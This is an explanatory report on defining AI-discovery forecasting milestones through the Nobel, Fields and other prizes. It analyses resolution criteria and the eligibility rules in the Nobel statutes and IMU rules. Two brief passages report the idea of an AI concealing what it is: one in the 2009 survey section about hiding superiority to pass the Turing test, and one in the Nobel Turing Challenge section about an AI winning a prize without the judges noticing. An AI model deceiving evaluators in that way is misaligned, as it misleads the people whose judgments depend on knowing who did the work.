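# Using the Nobel, Fields, Breakthrough and Turing prizes to define AI discovery milestones

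## Four things "an AI wins a Nobel Prize" can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often use a famous prize to mark an important discovery. The prize is usually the Nobel, though the Fields Medal in mathematics, the Turing Award in computing and the Breakthrough Prizes in science and mathematics can serve the same purpose. The typical question, "When will an AI win a Nobel Prize?", is ambiguous. Someone asking it may mean a medal for the machine, a medal for the people who built or used it, or just a very good discovery. These events could happen decades apart, and some may never happen.

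### Milestones, criteria and thresholds

A milestone is an event whose date people forecast because it would show that AI has reached a certain ability. Forecasters have used the Nobel Prize this way for some time. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants at a March 2009 conference when AI would reach four milestones: passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, "performing Nobel-quality scientific work", and surpassing the human level. The respondents agreed that the superhuman milestone would not come before the others, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One expected the Nobel milestone to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine capable of great science would still have to hide its superiority to pass for a person.

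A resolution criterion is the written test used to judge whether the answer to a forecasting question turned out to be yes, no or ambiguous. Its wording matters a great deal, as the 2009 survey shows. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary of the results, rewords the Nobel milestone as the ability to "produce science that would win a Nobel prize". This is slightly different from winning one, since excellent work often goes without a prize. Some respondents also asked which version of the Turing test to consider, and the organisers told them to imagine a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks.

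Loose wording makes the answers to an opinion survey less precise, but in a bet it can lead to a dispute over who won. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as selling something regularly or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

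Questions about discovery also need a significance threshold, the level of importance that a discovery must reach to count towards the milestone. Without one, the milestone has already been reached. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) describes his group's robot Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and revised its hypotheses in light of the results. King counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, and the main paper on it came out in 2009. Most people who ask about an AI winning a Nobel Prize mean a more important discovery than Adam's, but it is hard to specify how much more important it must be.

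Prizes are attractive for forecasting because experts with no stake in the forecast do the judging, the result is public, and everybody understands the name. The question writer does not have to define an important discovery, because a committee in Stockholm will do it. A Nobel Prize also seems to offer both rigour and relevance, which are hard to combine. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) puts this trade-off first among ten challenges for forecasting tournaments, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously. But the prize-awarding bodies, the academies and committees that choose the winners, are deciding whom to honour. Whether their decisions also measure what machines can do depends on what the forecaster meant by "an AI wins a Nobel Prize".

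### The four readings

In an invented case, an AI system called Heron works out in 2030 why a common form of dementia begins. The two biologists who run the laboratory chose the general topic and carry out the experiments that Heron proposes, but the decisive idea is Heron's. By 2032 other laboratories have confirmed the result, and leading neuroscientists rank it with past discoveries that won the medicine prize. In 2035 the Nobel Prize in Physics goes to the engineers whose methods made Heron possible. In 2041 the medicine prize goes to the two biologists for the dementia finding, and no prize ever names Heron.

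When did an AI win a Nobel Prize?

| Reading | What has to happen | Answer for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Award to an AI | The prize-awarding body names an AI system itself as the winner | Never |
| Award for building AI | People receive the prize for creating an AI system or the methods behind it | 2035 |
| Award for an AI-made discovery | People receive the prize for a finding that an AI system largely made | 2041 |
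| Prize-quality discovery | An AI makes a finding as important as those that win the prize, whether or not anyone receives one | 2032 |

A forecasting question that closed at the end of 2033 would resolve yes if it were about a prize-quality discovery and no if it used any of the other meanings, even though Heron's ability was the same in each case.

An AI-made discovery, here, is a finding in which the AI system, not the people directing it, supplied the decisive ideas or steps. That condition separates the biologists' prize from the engineers' prize, but the line is easy to blur in real cases. The 2024 Nobel Prizes, for example, went to pioneers of machine learning and, in part, to researchers behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. As Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025) points out, they honoured the science behind AI systems, not science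 that AI systems had done. King draws a similar line when he declines to call a predictive model such as AlphaFold an "AI scientist" merely because its predictions are valuable. People choose the model's problem, data and measure of success.

How much of the work the machine did is also separate from how important the result is. King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5 and notes that a level 3 system, which works within a question set by people, may make an important discovery, while a fully open-ended level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. A criterion for a prize-quality discovery therefore needs one test for the machine's share of the work and another for the importance of the result.

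### False yes and false no

A criterion can fail in two ways. It can produce a false yes, where events meet the criterion although AI lacks the ability the question was about, or a false no, where AI has the ability but events do not meet the criterion. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question with either problem misaligned, meaning that its wording diverges from its intent. A misaligned question can still be precise. A criterion can also use a stand-in for what the question is about, but the stand-in is only as reliable as its match with the real outcome. For example, a market on a presidential election can safely resolve by credible media reports because the reports nearly always match the result.

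Under some readings, the prize is a poor measure of AI discovery. The "award for building AI" reading is prone to a false yes, where the question resolves yes although no AI has discovered anything. In the invented case, the physics committee could have honoured the engineers even if Heron had only ever sorted photographs, because a prize for a method is not evidence that the method has discovered anything. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty it was meant to capture. Both problems would apply if a question about machine discovery resolved yes because of a prize for old algorithms.

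Award to an AI has the opposite weakness. If a prize-awarding body will only ever name people, the answer will be no however capable AI becomes, so a forecast of "never" may reflect the rules rather than AI's ability. Award for an AI-made discovery is better because it requires a real discovery, but it is slow and uncertain. Heron's biologists waited eleven years. If the committee had preferred a rival finding every year until they died, the result would have been a false no, as has happened with plenty of human discoveries. A false yes is also possible, if the press and the committee credit the machine with an idea that one of the biologists had.

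The last meaning is prize-quality discovery, which is closest to what most people seem to want to know. It does not depend on when a committee makes its awards or who is eligible for them. But it gives up nearly everything that made the prize attractive as a milestone. No outside body decides and announces the result, so somebody else has to judge whether the finding is as good as the ones that win. A forecaster who chose the Nobel Prize to avoid defining importance still has to define it.

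### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Much of the phrase's history involves one project, a grand challenge for AI that the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016. Kitano had already helped to found RoboCup, a contest whose aim is a team of robots that can beat the football world champions by 2050. He proposed the new challenge in two articles, *The Day AI Win the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*, in Japanese, and *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, in English. Both titles describe an award to an AI, but the goal in the English article is prize-quality discovery, by a system that makes major discoveries in biomedicine and is "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". A little later Kitano hopes for discoveries that "may go on to earn the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine", which sounds more like an award for an AI-made discovery, though he doesn't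 say who would receive it. The article sets no deadline for the challenge and mentions 2050 only as RoboCup's target.

The name and the 2050 target date came later. King dates the start of the Nobel Turing Challenge to a workshop in London in February 2020. By that October, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020) was advertising a talk on the project by Ayodeji Coker of the US Office of Naval Research Global. He was to present it as an effort to build AI systems capable of "Nobel-quality scientific discoveries" by 2050, a goal that doesn't require winning a prize.

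*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) made the prize part of the goal again, which was to build AI scientists that can "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". Read literally, this means an AI must receive the award by that date, but a page later Kitano calls winning the prize a "symbolic target" for the level of discovery he has in mind. He says the project's value lies in building machines that keep making discoveries by themselves "rather than winning any award". He chose the symbol because he thinks a grand challenge advances fastest with an "audacious yet provocative goal", and he intended this one to stir up some controversy.

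Kitano's real aim is also more demanding than winning one prize. He writes that a single discovery would not be sufficient and that the system must produce a continuous flow of them. Heron's dementia finding, however brilliant, would not meet that standard on its own.

The literal reading persisted, partly because Kitano himself entertained the idea of an AI whose work reaches the Nobel committee under a human identity. *When robots become researchers*, a publicity piece from his institute, OIST, describes his goal for the project as "an AI scientist that can win a Nobel prize" without the judges noticing. *The Nobel Turing Challenge*, an OxTalks abstract for a talk at Oxford, mentions discoveries "worthy of the Nobel Prize" and, in the next sentence, a committee that unwittingly honours a machine.

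Among the people running the Challenge, however, the wording settled on prize-quality discovery. The organisers of an October 2023 workshop near Stockholm noted in its schedule, put online by the Swedish AI research programme WASP (2024), that the Nobel Prizes are exclusively for human scientists. They suggested an annual prize for AI systems alone, with a new committee to judge the work that the Nobel committee would not. The Challenge would be met when that prize went to research that people recognised as equal to Nobel-winning work or better. The background note to *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, which came out of the same workshop and which King and Kitano both signed, also gives the goal as "Nobel-quality scientific discoveries".

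King's 2026 restatement is the plainest. His target is AI scientists that work highly autonomously and match or surpass the best human scientists, "including discoveries of Nobel quality". He says that the Nobel reference is symbolic and that the issue is not "whether a machine can legally receive a prize". His conditions for judging success do not include an award. Like Kitano, he wants a continuing engine of discovery rather than an isolated success.

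So the headline and the intended meaning have differed since 2016, and press coverage has used both. The Manila Times (2024) wondered whether AI might "even win a Nobel Prize" and in the next sentence described research "worthy of" one. Scientific American did the same a year later, with "win its own Nobel" above the article and "worthy of a Nobel prize" inside it. Mixing the two is acceptable in a newspaper but not in a forecasting question. Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, requires a question's title to match its resolution conditions, and its *Question Approval Checklist* rules out a headline that makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. As a title for Kitano's aim, "an AI wins a Nobel Prize" is too strong because it requires a medal, and too weak because one medal would be enough.

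The difference affects how to score forecasts that people have already made. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, told Scientific American that AI would be able to make a Nobel-standard finding "by 2030 at the latest". King thought it almost certain that AI systems would "get good enough to win Nobel prizes", and was unsure only whether it would take 50 years or 10. Both were predicting what AI will be able to do, so checking the announcements from Stockholm in October 2030 would test a different claim.

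## Who can win a Nobel Prize under the statutes

Three layers of rules determine who can win a Nobel Prize. Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 created the prizes. The statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages the money, interpret the will and set the conditions that all the prizes share. Each prize-awarding body also has its own special regulations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, chooses them in physiology or medicine. The economics prize, which Sweden's central bank added in 1968, has separate statutes.

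Neither the will nor the Foundation's statutes mention AI, but a clause may still exclude an AI outright, or exclude most members of any large team, human or not. Other clauses are merely worded with a human winner in mind. Such wording is common in the statutes, and it is weaker evidence that an AI is ineligible than a clause that actually excludes one.

### "The person" who made the discovery

Nobel split the yearly income of his fund into five parts. He left the physics share to "the person who shall have made" the field's most important discovery or invention, and used the same wording for chemistry and for physiology or medicine. On a literal reading, the word "person" is the clearest obstacle to giving an AI the prize. Nobel also asked the judges to disregard the candidates' nationality, which makes sense only if the candidates have one.

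The word "person" in the English translation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Swedish text says *den som*, "the one who", and has no noun meaning "person". Nobel surely had people in mind, but an argument from the definition of "person" depends partly on the translation. The wording also hasn't confined the prizes to individuals. Nobel used it for the peace prize too, which he left to "the person" who had done the most for fraternity between nations, and its committee has often chosen organisations. In the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024), the AI researcher Nello Cristianini asks whether a prize open to institutions could also include "other non-human entities, such as an AI system".

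The will could also exclude the people who work with an AI, because the prize is for whoever *made* the discovery. In the invented case of Heron, a strict reader could conclude that nobody can win, however important the finding, because the AI system is not a person and the two biologists who ran the laboratory did not make the discovery.

The statutes are less restrictive, since they attach the prize to a "work". Scientific American's *How Does Sharing a Nobel Prize Work?* notes this shift from person to work and describes the tension between the two as still unresolved. But section 4 refers to a work that persons have "produced", and no clause defines how much they must have contributed, so the prize-awarding bodies have to decide.

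### Nomination and merit

Under section 7, a candidate needs a written nomination from someone entitled to make one. The physics and chemistry committees send out invitations every September, and nominations must arrive before 1 February. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* give the right to nominate to members of the Academy and of the two committees, past winners of the Academy's prizes, and professors of physics and chemistry in the Nordic countries. Professors at six or more other universities and any other scientists the Academy invites can also nominate. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet* contain a separate list for the medicine prize.

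The physics and chemistry list restricts who may nominate a candidate, but not who or what they may nominate. A physics professor in Uppsala could therefore nominate Heron, though the committee might discard the nomination.

Section 7 also bars personal applications, so neither an AI nor a human physicist could apply on their own behalf. The list of nominators presupposes human beings, but it includes earlier winners, so an AI that won the physics prize would arguably gain the right to nominate candidates for later prizes.

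Under section 5, a work can win only if "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown it to have the outstanding importance that the will intends. This test of merit applies to the work, not its author, so it does not bar an AI. It is a vague significance threshold because it gives no measure of importance, and committee members have had to supply their own. The science committees have also found a winner in every field every year since 1943, so a discovery has to beat that year's rivals as well as reach the standard.

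Gaining the "experience" needed to judge a discovery takes time. Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year, but section 2 of the statutes allows prizes for the most recent achievements and for older ones whose significance has only recently become apparent. Scientific American calculated that the gap between the key research and the prize averaged 20 years from 1901 to 2023. At that pace, a discovery made in 2026 would win in 2046. Under section 8, nominators are asked to attach the publications that support their case, so they would have little to attach if a company kept its AI's best result to itself.

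### Three persons at most

Section 4 allows a committee to divide a prize between at most two works and at most three people. In 2020 Roger Penrose received half of the physics prize for his theoretical work on black holes, while Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half for discovering a supermassive object at the centre of the galaxy. The winners need not have worked together or in the same era. The 1986 physics prize went to Ernst Ruska for a microscope he developed in 1933 and to two others for one they built in 1981. One prize could therefore reward both an AI-made discovery and a purely human one, so a resolution criterion has to specify whether a share of a prize counts.

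The number three dates from 1898, when some of Nobel's heirs gave up their claims on the estate in return for certain promises. One was that no prize would ever "be divided into more than three prizes at most". An early handbook, Project Runeberg's *Sweden*, summarises the rule on joint work as applying to "two or more persons", while the wording in section 4 is now "two or three". The explicit limit on persons therefore appears to have been added later.

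The Nobel Foundation's count of shared prizes runs to 2023, and nine science prizes have followed. In 2024 the physics prize went to Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield, the pioneers of neural networks discussed in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, while three people won in chemistry and two in medicine. Every science prize in 2025 had three winners, including the physics and medicine prizes that Manenkov and Corder (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In 2026 there was one winner in physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) names two, and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026) names three. These are the totals from 1901 to 2026:

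| Prize | One winner | Two winners | Three winners | All prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 48 | 33 | 39 | 120 |
| Chemistry | 63 | 26 | 29 | 118 |
| Physiology or medicine | 40 | 36 | 41 | 117 |
| Total | 151 | 95 | 109 | 355 |

(Anyone who checks these figures against Scientific American's chart will find 25 two-winner years for medicine up to 2023, where the Foundation has 35. Only 35 makes the years add up.)

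Committees have split 57% of the science prizes, and 31% went to three people, the maximum. Five of the nine prizes since 2024 went to three people.

Sometimes the three-person limit clearly keeps someone from winning. In 2002 Raymond Davis and Masatoshi Koshiba shared the physics prize for detecting cosmic neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and Riccardo Giacconi was the third laureate, for work in X-ray astronomy. Davis had compared his measurements with predictions made by his long-time collaborator John Bahcall. Physics World judged that Bahcall would surely have shared the prize if Giacconi had already won one.

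Committees can name fewer winners than the limit allows. The 2026 physics prize, also for neutrinos, went only to Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for "decisive contributions" to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory and the discovery made with it. IceCube consists of light sensors spread through a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. IceCube (2026) describes itself as a collaboration of 450 scientists from 58 institutions in 14 countries.

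Other people also had some claim to the idea. The Russian physicist Moisey Markov was the first to propose looking for neutrinos in large natural bodies of water or ice, according to *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026). Halzen's 1988 paper on the South Pole had a co-author, John Learned. The Academy could have named two more people but gave the prize to Halzen alone. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) calls his "vision and scientific leadership" fundamental to the observatory. Hundreds of other people carried out that vision, and Halzen spoke of having delivered "the recognition that this great collaboration deserves".

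The limit of three laureates per prize would apply to an AI that was one of many contributors, just as it applies to human contributors. If an AI were eligible, it would have to take one of the three places from a human scientist, and a committee that passed over 449 members of IceCube could easily pass over an AI too.

The limit also makes it hard to recognise an award for an AI-made discovery. The official citation identifies the winners and the work, but no clause requires the committee to state who contributed what. Cristianini notes in the University of Bath's *AI was central to two of 2024’s Nobel prize categories* (2024) that scientific papers may have 30 authors or more, and doubts that it will always be possible to tell scientists' contributions from those of their AI tools. In Heron's case, the citation might name two biologists "for discovering the cause" of the disease and omit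 the AI. A question writer would have to check the scientific papers or the laboratory's records to find out who had the idea.

A committee might also use Halzen's award to justify honouring the biologists. He conceived an instrument and led the team that used it. A committee could treat an AI system as another instrument and give the prize to whoever saw what it could do. The comparison is imperfect because the sensors in the ice only recorded flashes of light, while an AI system may also propose a theory. But this approach would avoid the strict reading of the will, under which nobody could win.

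Press reports will not always make these distinctions. IceCube's announcement describes the observatory as a technical tour de force, "which is why it has been awarded the Nobel prize", although the Academy had named only Halzen. A headline could easily credit an AI with a person's prize in the same way.

### Institutions and the Peace Prize

Only the last paragraph of section 4 expressly allows a winner who is not an individual human. It lets each prize-awarding body decide whether its prize can go to "an institution or association". This power is old, since the Project Runeberg handbook already mentions it. The Academy could apparently have used it to name the IceCube collaboration without changing the statutes.

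None of the 355 Nobel science prizes has gone to an organisation. The Nobel Foundation counts 30 awards to organisations between 1901 and 2023, all of them Peace Prizes. They went to 27 organisations, some of which won more than once, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, which won three times. The science prizes awarded since 2023 have also gone to individuals.

Nobel's will gives all five prizes to "the person" who did something, but the Peace Prize has a different judge, a five-member committee elected by the Norwegian parliament. It works under the Nobel Foundation's *Special Regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize*, first adopted in 1905. Unlike the science bodies, this committee has used its discretion to give prizes to institutions. The subject probably plays a part as well, because relief work and disarmament campaigns often continue for decades under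 one name, whoever is in charge. In 1995 the committee divided the prize between the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash movement, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, even though section 4 refers to those who share a prize as "persons".

This history gives Cristianini's question some force, because if "the person" can be the Red Cross, it does not have to mean a human being. The counterargument is that the Red Cross qualifies under an express permission that covers only institutions and associations, which, unlike an AI system, consist of people. Arguably, the statutes would not have needed that permission if "the person" had already been open-ended. The counterargument seems stronger as a reading of the text, though the prize-awarding bodies have never had to choose between the two.

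The clause might matter more for AI companies. A committee willing to use it could give a science prize to the firm that built an AI system. Some newspapers would report that the AI had won, but the winner would be the firm. Depending on the citation, the prize would be for building AI or for a discovery made by AI.

### Winners who have died

Section 4 also excludes work by "a person since deceased", although a winner who dies between the announcement and the ceremony keeps the prize. The present rule dates from 1974. Before that, committees made two posthumous awards, to the poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt in 1931 and to UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld in 1961.

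This wording presupposes a human life. A company can withdraw a model from use and keep the files, and the statutes provide no way to decide whether such a model is dead. The rule has a more practical effect on the scientists who work with AI. If the wait for a prize averages 20 years, some of those directing AI systems today will die before a committee reaches their work. The AI may still be running, but without a living person to honour, the committee would have no obvious winner. A forecast about an award for an AI-made discovery therefore depends partly on how long the AI's human partners will live.

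The best evidence of how the Nobel Foundation interprets its statutes is a case involving the rule against posthumous prizes. In 2011 the Nobel Assembly named Ralph Steinman as one of the winners in medicine three days after he had died. Read literally, the rule made his work ineligible. The Foundation's board considered the rule's purpose and concluded that Steinman should remain a laureate because the Assembly hadn't known of his death when it announced the prize.

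So the board will set aside the literal wording when it thinks the rule was not meant for the case. Whether this helps an AI depends on which purpose the board considers. Nobel wanted to reward those who "have conferred the greatest benefit to humankind", and an advocate for Heron could point to the patients. An opponent could answer that a prize exists to honour people, and that a gap in the wording should not defeat that aim. The precedent is also narrow. In 2011 the board was protecting a decision the Assembly had already made in good faith about a human scientist, which is much easier than admitting a new kind of winner.

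### The lecture, the cheque and the closed files

On 10 December each winner receives a cheque, a diploma and a gold medal. Under section 9, winners should also give a lecture on their work "whenever this is possible", no later than six months after that date. A winner would need a bank account to cash the cheque and the ability to speak to give the lecture, but doing these things is not a condition of winning. If a winner declines the prize, or does not cash the cheque before 1 October of the next year, the Foundation keeps the money.

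Past winners have missed nearly every part of the ceremony. The Foundation still lists Jean-Paul Sartre, who turned down the 1964 literature prize, as a laureate. Hitler forbade three German scientists to accept their prizes, and they later received the diploma and medal but not the money. In 2010 the peace laureate, Liu Xiaobo, was under arrest in China, and an empty chair represented him in Oslo. If a committee named an AI, the award would stand even though the AI could not lecture or open a bank account.

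A human winner also could not make an AI a laureate by handing over the medal. In January 2026 the Foundation stated that a Nobel Prize cannot be transferred to anyone else, according to News First's *Nobel Body Reaffirms Prize Integrity Rules* (2026). If Heron's biologists announced that the prize really belonged to Heron, the list of laureates would stay the same.

Section 10 forbids appeals and keeps the nominations, the expert opinions and any disagreement among the judges secret. A prize-awarding body may open its files for historical research after at least 50 years, but does not have to. Under the Academy's special regulations, material on a named person's research also stays closed while that person is alive. The files on Halzen's prize will therefore stay closed until October 2076 at the earliest.

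These rules don't bar an AI, but they make forecasting harder. "Will anyone nominate an AI for the physics prize by 2030?" is a bad question because nominators may talk, but the Academy will not confirm what they say. The secrecy also hides why a candidate didn't win. Outsiders could not tell whether a committee rejected Heron for being a machine, found its work too weak, or never received a nomination for it. Because nobody can appeal, a rejected candidate cannot obtain a public ruling on what "the person" means.

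### How the rules could change

Section 23 sets out how to amend the statutes. A prize-awarding body, the Foundation's board or the trustees (15 representatives elected by the prize-awarding bodies) can propose an amendment. If the board or a prize-awarding body proposes it, the trustees give an opinion on it. The prize-awarding bodies then vote. The Academy of Sciences has two votes, while the Nobel Assembly, the Norwegian Nobel Committee and the Swedish Academy, which awards the literature prize, have one each. The board may adopt the amendment only if it receives at least three of the five votes.

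The Academy of Sciences therefore cannot change the statutes alone, but it needs the support of only one other body. The other three bodies can also reach three votes without it. If a proposal affects the interests of only one prize-awarding body, that body must approve it. An amendment that opened just the physics and chemistry prizes to AI would presumably need the Academy's consent, and one limited to medicine would need the Nobel Assembly's. The board can refuse an amendment even after a successful vote.

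Section 23 does not provide for changing Nobel's will, on which the statutes are based. The statutes can interpret the will generously, however, as section 2 does by turning "the preceding year" into a period that may cover decades. The heirs who signed the 1898 settlement gave up any right to protest against such interpretations. The settlement also lists principles from which there is to be "no departure", including the limit of three prizes. It is arguable whether letting four people share one prize would breach that limit, because the settlement limits the number of prizes, while section 4 limits the number of persons. No such principle protects the word "person", so defining it to include an AI might, on paper, meet fewer obstacles than letting a fourth physicist share the award, though Swedish law on foundations could limit either change.

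The prize-awarding bodies have shown no sign of wanting this. The two changes that stand out, the 1974 rule on posthumous awards and an apparent change from "two or more persons" to a maximum of three, both made the rules more restrictive. The Foundation does not appear to have adopted any amendment or issued any ruling on AI in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026 it said that it upholds the will and its stipulations, but that statement was about prizes being passed on to others.

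The debate about whether an AI could win has taken place outside the statutes. KTH's *Can AI receive a Nobel Prize?* (2023) announces a conversation among three researchers at the Nobel Prize Museum in Stockholm. In *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, Grove (2026) asked several laureates, including Michael Levitt, who won the chemistry prize in 2013 and said he had been "completely blown away" by AI in the past year. Laureates like Levitt can nominate candidates, but being a laureate does not give them a vote under section 23.

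The current rules do not explicitly exclude machines. The main obstacle to giving an AI the prize is the phrase "the person", together with 125 years of practice. The table below shows what each clause does and who can change it.

| Clause | Effect on an AI | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Will: "the person" who made the discovery | Bars an award to an AI on a literal reading, and may also exclude people whose AI made the discovery | Section 23 does not cover the will, but an amendment to the statutes could reinterpret it |
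| Section 7: written nomination, no personal applications | No bar, though an AI would need a qualified nominator | The Academy or the Nobel Assembly for its own list of nominators, section 23 for the ban |
| Section 5: outstanding importance | No bar, because the test applies to the work | Section 23 |
| Section 4: two works and three persons | Bars only large teams, but an AI would have to take a place from a human | Section 23, within the limits of the 1898 settlement |
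| Section 4: no work by the deceased | Presupposes a human, and can leave an AI-made discovery without an eligible partner | Section 23, with the board interpreting the rule in hard cases |
| Section 4: institutions and associations | Does not cover an AI on an ordinary reading, but could let an AI company win | Each prize-awarding body can decide for its own prize |
| Section 9: lecture, cheque and medal | Presupposes a human, but is not a condition of winning | Section 23 |
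| Section 10: no appeals, files closed for at least 50 years | No bar, but hides whether a committee considered an AI | Section 23 |

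## Who can win a Fields Medal

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so a forecast about AI and mathematics has to use another prize. The best known is the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union (IMU) presents every four years at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

Under its statutes, the Fields Medal goes to "an individual mathematician" whose 40th birthday falls on or after 1 January of the congress year. It recognises outstanding achievement "for existing work and for the promise of future achievement", according to the IMU's *Fields Medal* page. The IMU's Executive Committee appoints a prize committee, which must choose two to four winners, preferably four. The prize committee should try to cover a range of mathematical fields, and it may choose someone nobody nominated.

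### Which clause keeps an AI out

The age limit does not exclude a new AI system. If release counts as birth, a system released in 2026 turns 40 in 2066 and would still be eligible at that year's congress. It would not need a nomination either, because the committee can act without one. The criterion of future promise might favour a machine, but AI companies replace their models so quickly that the one that proved the theorem could be out of service by the congress. The committee would then have to decide whether a successor with the same name was the same candidate.

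The exclusion therefore rests on the words "individual mathematician". The Union probably added "individual" to exclude teams of co-authors, not computers. In 2016 an IMU committee reviewing the prizes noted that the Fields guidelines did not mention sharing, but pointed to the phrase "an individual" in the rules of another prize, the Chern Medal. So "individual" seems to have entered the Fields statutes later. The word also excludes companies. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Neither company could receive a medal for its proof, however highly the committee rated the result.

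The remaining term is "mathematician", which the statutes do not define. An advocate for an AI could argue that anything capable of proving deep theorems is a mathematician. But the Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), under which credit "should not be given to automated systems". Ulrike Tillmann, the Union's vice president, added that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". The endorsement does not change the statutes, but it is good evidence of how the Union would read them.

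The Chern Medal has an explicit bar to AI winners. Under the IMU's *Statutes for the Chern Medal Award*, "all living, natural persons" are eligible. In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or other body that the law treats as a person. An AI would be ineligible even if a parliament gave AI systems legal personality, because they would then be legal persons, not natural ones. The IMU adopted these statutes in 2007, so the drafters more likely had companies and the dead in mind than machines.

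The Union's four main research prizes compare as follows:

| Prize | Who can win | Age limit | Can several people share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields Medal | "An individual mathematician" | 40th birthday not before 1 January of the congress year | No |
| Abacus Medal | "A mathematician" | Same as the Fields Medal | Probably not |
| Chern Medal | "Living, natural persons" | None | No |
| Gauss Prize | Individuals, or a "group of persons" | None | Yes |

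The IMU gives the Abacus Medal for the mathematics of information science, including the "modelling of intelligence", so a young researcher could win it for building AI. That might produce a false yes for a question about "an IMU prize for AI". The Gauss Prize, for mathematics that has had an impact outside the field, is the most open of the four, but the IMU still describes its possible winners as individuals and persons.

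### The 2016 review

In January 2016 eight mathematicians advised the Union on whether to let collaborators share its awards and whether to relax the age limit. They recommended neither change and gave their reasons in IMU (2016).

The members unanimously opposed sharing a Fields Medal. They recognised that much mathematics is now joint work and that separating the contributions can be unfair. But a rule on sharing would cause trouble whenever one partner was under 40 and the other over it. Joint awards might also multiply the winners and let a divided committee avoid choosing between candidates. If two people prove a landmark result together, the committee can already give each of them a medal. The members also noted that the prizes are "for people, not particular pieces of work". This point matters most for forecasting, because a question about an AI-made discovery is about a particular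 piece of work.

As an extreme case, the reviewers imagined a group of mathematicians proving the Riemann hypothesis, some of them too old for the medal. Honouring only the young ones would look unjust, and honouring them all would undermine the age limit. The reviewers still advised against changing the rules in advance. They expected the Union's president to consult colleagues and former presidents if such a case arose, and they left open whether the Union's leaders could overrule the published guidelines. That possibility is the nearest thing to an exception, and it might conceivably help an AI, but the leaders would have to use it and their Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration.

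All but one of the reviewers wanted to keep the age limit. The arguments for relaxing it were that advances take longer as mathematics gets more complicated, that the limit favours problem-solvers over theory-builders, and that it disadvantages people who take career breaks, particularly women. The majority replied that nobody could write exceptions that were both precise and widely acceptable. The limit also distinguishes the Union's awards from richer ones such as the Breakthrough Prizes. The dissenter would have kept 40, but as a guideline, which could have allowed a medal for Andrew Wiles, who completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 41.

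### Medals only in 2030, 2034 and 2038

The latest congress took place in Philadelphia in July 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), and the IMU lists the next one for 2030. If the four-year cycle holds, the following medals will be awarded in 2034 and 2038, and a Fields criterion can be met only in years when a congress is held.

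The four-year schedule makes some natural questions useless. The answer to "Will an AI-made proof win a Fields Medal by the end of 2029?" is certain to be no, whatever AI does in the meantime. A question that closes in December 2033 depends only on the 2030 congress. A forecaster who thinks that AI will reach the required level in 2031 should give 2034 as the earliest possible date, so a graph of the forecast would rise in steps four years apart.

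A discovery can also come too late for the next round of medals. The reviewers in 2016 thought the committees were making their final decisions too early, and suggested deciding one or two months before the congress. A proof that appears in the spring of 2030 may therefore have to wait until 2034. The four-year cycle isn't guaranteed either, since the Union's list of past committees has none between 1936 and 1950. A careful criterion would specify what happens if the Union postpones a congress.

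The four-year cycle and the age limit together put people born in some years at a disadvantage, which the reviewers called being "unfavourably born mod(4)". A mathematician born on 31 December 1989 had a last chance in Philadelphia, at the age of 36, while one born a day later is still eligible in 2030, at 40. If each directed an AI to a great proof between the two congresses, only the younger could win a medal for it. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, dates the Riemann hypothesis proof by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude to 20 November 2026, four months after the Philadelphia congress.

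### What a medal for the human would show

Suppose that in 2030 the committee awards a Fields Medal to a 36-year-old number theorist who directed an AI system to the proof of a famous conjecture. The award would show that the committee was willing to honour someone who works this way. A citation naming the theorem would also show that leading mathematicians considered the result important.

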